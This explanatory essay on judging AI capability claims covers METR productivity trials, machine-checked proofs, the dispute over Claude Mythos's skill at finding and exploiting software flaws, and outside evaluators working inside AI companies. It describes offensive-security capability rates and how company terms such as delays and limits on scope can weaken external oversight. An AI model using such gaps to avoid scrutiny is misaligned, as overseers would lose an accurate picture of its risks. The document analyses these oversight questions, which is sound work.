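METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools and published early results in February 2026. Programmers who had returned from the first trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent less, but both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR did not trust these estimates, because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so the trial probably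 underestimated its benefit. METR thought AI was speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier, but could no longer use this method to measure by how much.

The trial from early 2025 is still good evidence that people misjudge their own speed, but the models it tested are now several generations old, so its results are a poor guide to programming in December 2026.

### Why the results can all be true

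| Test | Who does the work | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, November 2026 | AI alone | A client would accept the project | 41.3% of projects for the best model |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | AI alone | The work meets the employee standard | No task |
| METR, early 2025 | A programmer, with or without AI | Less working time | 19% more time with AI |

A promoter of AI would quote the top row and a sceptic the other two, but the tests cover different work and different models. An employer may also be harder to satisfy than a client who has paid $200. METR measured how using AI affected the speed of experts working on programs they already knew well. Such an expert may lose time explaining the program to an AI and correcting the answer, even if the same AI would greatly help a newcomer.

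The way small errors add up explains much of the rest. Suppose a project has ten requirements, a client rejects it if any one is missing, and an agent has the same chance p of meeting each, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing the project is p^10. At 69 per cent per requirement, it finishes about 2.5 per cent of projects. At 83 per cent it finishes about 16 per cent, and at 91.5 per cent about 41 per cent. Fairly steady improvement on individual requirements can therefore look like a sudden leap in finished projects. But an agent that meets 82 per cent of the requirements, as Claude Fable 5.2 did for Epoch AI, would still finish only about one such project in seven. Real requirements are not independent and some are much harder than others, so these figures are illustrations, not estimates.

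### Proofs that a computer can check

Some claims can be checked with little need to trust the company. In November, Anthropic announced a formalised proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in the 1990s. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A formalised proof is written in enough detail for a program to check every step. Lean, the best-known of these programs, accepts a step only if it follows by the rules of logic from what came before. The part of Lean that does the checking is small, and specialists have examined it for years. If Lean accepts the proof, it makes no difference whether a person or an AI wrote it, or how much the author boasted beforehand.

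A reader still has to check that the theorem in the file is the one in the announcement. This is easy for Fermat's theorem, whose statement takes one line. It is harder for a theorem about the security of an encryption system, because the definitions can run to many pages, and a correct proof that starts from the wrong definition proves the wrong thing. Lean also cannot confirm Anthropic's claim that the work took 30 hours.

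A proof checker cannot show what a theorem means in practice. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of results by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a type of encryption based on problems about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Its designers hope that quantum computers will not be able to break it. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems, and one describes a new attack. The proofs are machine-checked. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, meaning the work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential.

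Take a problem of size n = 1,024. A method that needs n² steps takes about a million, and one that needs 2ⁿ takes a number with 309 digits. A quasi-polynomial method might need n raised to the power log₂ n, which is 1,024¹⁰, or about 10³⁰ steps. That would be an enormous theoretical advance on 2ⁿ, but the method would still be far too slow to use.

A newspaper could easily have reported such a result as "AI breaks encryption". In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, took the attack seriously and expected others to improve it. But the panel found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards built on lattices, and advised organisations to keep replacing their older encryption with the new kind. On 3 December NIST, the American standards agency, said it remained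 confident in its standards. Someone who heard only about the theorem might have stopped the replacement, against the panel's advice.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it would not release to the public. According to *5 Takes on Mythos*, the company called the model a "step-change" in offensive computer security and said it had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

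Many people suspected that the warnings about Claude Mythos were publicity. Four days later, *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post, said the industry had gone back to "building hype by claiming models are too dangerous to release". Its author did not think the model was a fraud, though, and found it very plausible that Mythos was the first of a new generation of much larger models. *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* criticised an alarmed column in the *New York Times*. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, called the affair "an amazingly successful marketing stunt".

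Nobody outside Anthropic could test whether its claims about Mythos were publicity, because that depends on the company's motives. Anthropic had said that Mythos was much better than earlier models at both finding flaws and exploiting them. Finding a flaw is like noticing that a window does not lock, and exploiting it is like getting into the house. These claims were easier to test once people separated them.

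*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, by a professional security tester, reviews the sceptics' three main pieces of evidence. The most widely quoted came from the company AISLE, which tested eight cheaper models on two of the flaws Mythos had found. AISLE gave the models hints and showed them the relevant piece of code, which made the task much easier than searching a whole program. All eight recognised one flaw, but only one model fully identified the other. When another company, Semgrep, told existing models which file to look in and simply asked them to find flaws, none identified either one. AISLE's researchers said they had not tested whether the cheaper models could build a working attack, but many people who quoted them left this out.

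AISLE sells software that finds flaws, so it had a reason to say that nobody needed Mythos. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who called the announcement marketing and relied on AISLE's research, advises the company. Self-interest doesn't make AISLE's research or Anthropic's claims wrong, but anyone who discounts one for that reason should discount the other too.

Sceptics also noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, did about as well as Mythos on several tests. Epoch AI later found two reasons. Some of the tests had used an early version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5 in ability. On others, both models scored near the maximum, so there was no room for a difference. On a harder test, ExploitBench, Mythos gained full control in 16 to 18 of 41 cases, and GPT-5.5 in one or two.

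Stenberg based his complaint on his own experience with cURL, where Mythos had found one minor flaw and other AI tools had earlier found a dozen or more. This is good evidence about cURL, but programmers and AI tools had searched that program more thoroughly than almost any other, so there may have been little left to find. Firefox's developers, by contrast, fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026 and credited 271 of them to Mythos.

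Readers needed to treat some of Anthropic's own figures with the same care. In one of its tests, on a version of Firefox without some of its defences, Mythos built a working attack in 72 per cent of attempts, compared with about 1 per cent for an earlier model. But nearly all of Mythos's successes used the same two flaws, and when Anthropic removed them, Mythos fully succeeded in only 4.4 per cent of attempts. Anthropic published both figures, but people who wanted to impress their readers quoted the 72 per cent.

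In June 2026 Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well models exploit flaws. It estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. It was much less sure of any lead in finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million worth of use, so organisations were searching much harder than before, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

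Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws held up well, but its claim about finding them went somewhat beyond the public evidence. People who dismissed the whole announcement as "just hype" were wrong about the model, though they may have been right about some things concerning the company. Even seven months of expected progress can leave people unprepared. *Claude Mythos #3* describes the model as roughly what one should expect from a larger system after that much time, but says it had still crossed a threshold at which its abilities became dangerous.

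### Evaluators inside the companies

The dispute lasted two months partly because hardly anyone could examine the model. In late 2026 the two leading American companies began letting outside evaluators work inside them, on different terms.

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access much like that of Anthropic's own employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works on an agreed range of subjects and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and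 ask to delay publication.

METR has already used its position to assess how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) reports that METR published the assessment on 5 November 2026, four days before the company released new models. An outsider could not have measured this, and people would have had little reason to believe Anthropic's own estimate.

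The usefulness of such a report depends on the terms agreed with the company. If the company can delay publication, an accurate report may come out after the model has been replaced. If it can limit what the evaluators examine, their findings may all be correct but leave out the most dangerous part. Redactions do less harm when the report marks them, because readers then know that something is missing and can ask why. Bank examiners have access by law, but METR needs the company's consent, which gives its staff some reason to avoid a quarrel. The right to publish without a company veto reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

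### A forecast for the end of 2027

Musk has forecast that Tesla's unsupervised self-driving will work "everywhere on Earth" in 2027, and there is enough evidence to estimate the probability that he is right.

The claim is almost impossible to prove wrong, because Musk made it conditional on regulators' approval. A testable version is that by 31 December 2027, Tesla will carry paying members of the public in at least one country outside the United States, with nobody supervising from inside the car. This is far less than Musk promised, and if the software works all over the world, Tesla should be able to run a taxi service in one foreign country. A video of a Tesla driving itself through Rome would be weak evidence for the claim, which is about reliable use by a set date.

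One of the eleven driverless-car promises in the earlier table came true on time, which gives a base rate of 15 per cent with Laplace's correction. Musk's forecasts did worse, with two successes among the 34 that have fallen due, or 8 per cent after the same correction. Both rates are already based on what companies promised, so Musk's 99 per cent confidence is no reason to raise them.

Measured progress is a reason to raise the estimated probability that Tesla will open its driverless service abroad by the end of 2027. The service grew very fast in the autumn of 2026, though only within Texas and Florida. Such growth is perhaps twice as likely if Tesla is going to open abroad by then as if it is not. The factor of two is a judgement, and another person might choose three. It raises an estimate of 15 per cent to 27 per cent, and an estimate of 8 per cent to 15 per cent.

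These figures leave out two things. The restated claim is easier to meet than most of the promises in the table, which were about whole markets or very large fleets, and that raises the estimate. The need for foreign regulators to agree lowers it. So far, those in Europe have approved only Tesla's driver assistance. Waymo opened its service in Phoenix to the public in 2020, and in September 2026 it was still preparing its first foreign cities. If the two effects roughly cancel out, a fair estimate is 20 per cent. For driving everywhere on Earth in 2027, 1 per cent seems high.

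The usual delay suggests a later date. Eight of the eleven promises fell due at least three years ago, and three of those eight came true within about three years of their deadlines. With Laplace's correction, that gives a probability of 40 per cent. Doubling the odds to account for Tesla's progress, as before, raises it to 57 per cent. So it is slightly more likely than not that Tesla will have a driverless service in another country by the end of 2030.

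The forecast should be checked on 31 December 2027, with an earlier look at the end of June. If no foreign regulator has given Tesla permission by the end of June, 10 per cent would be more sensible than 20. The 20 per cent forecast will get a Brier score of 0.04 if Tesla has no foreign service at the end of the year, and 0.64 if it has one.
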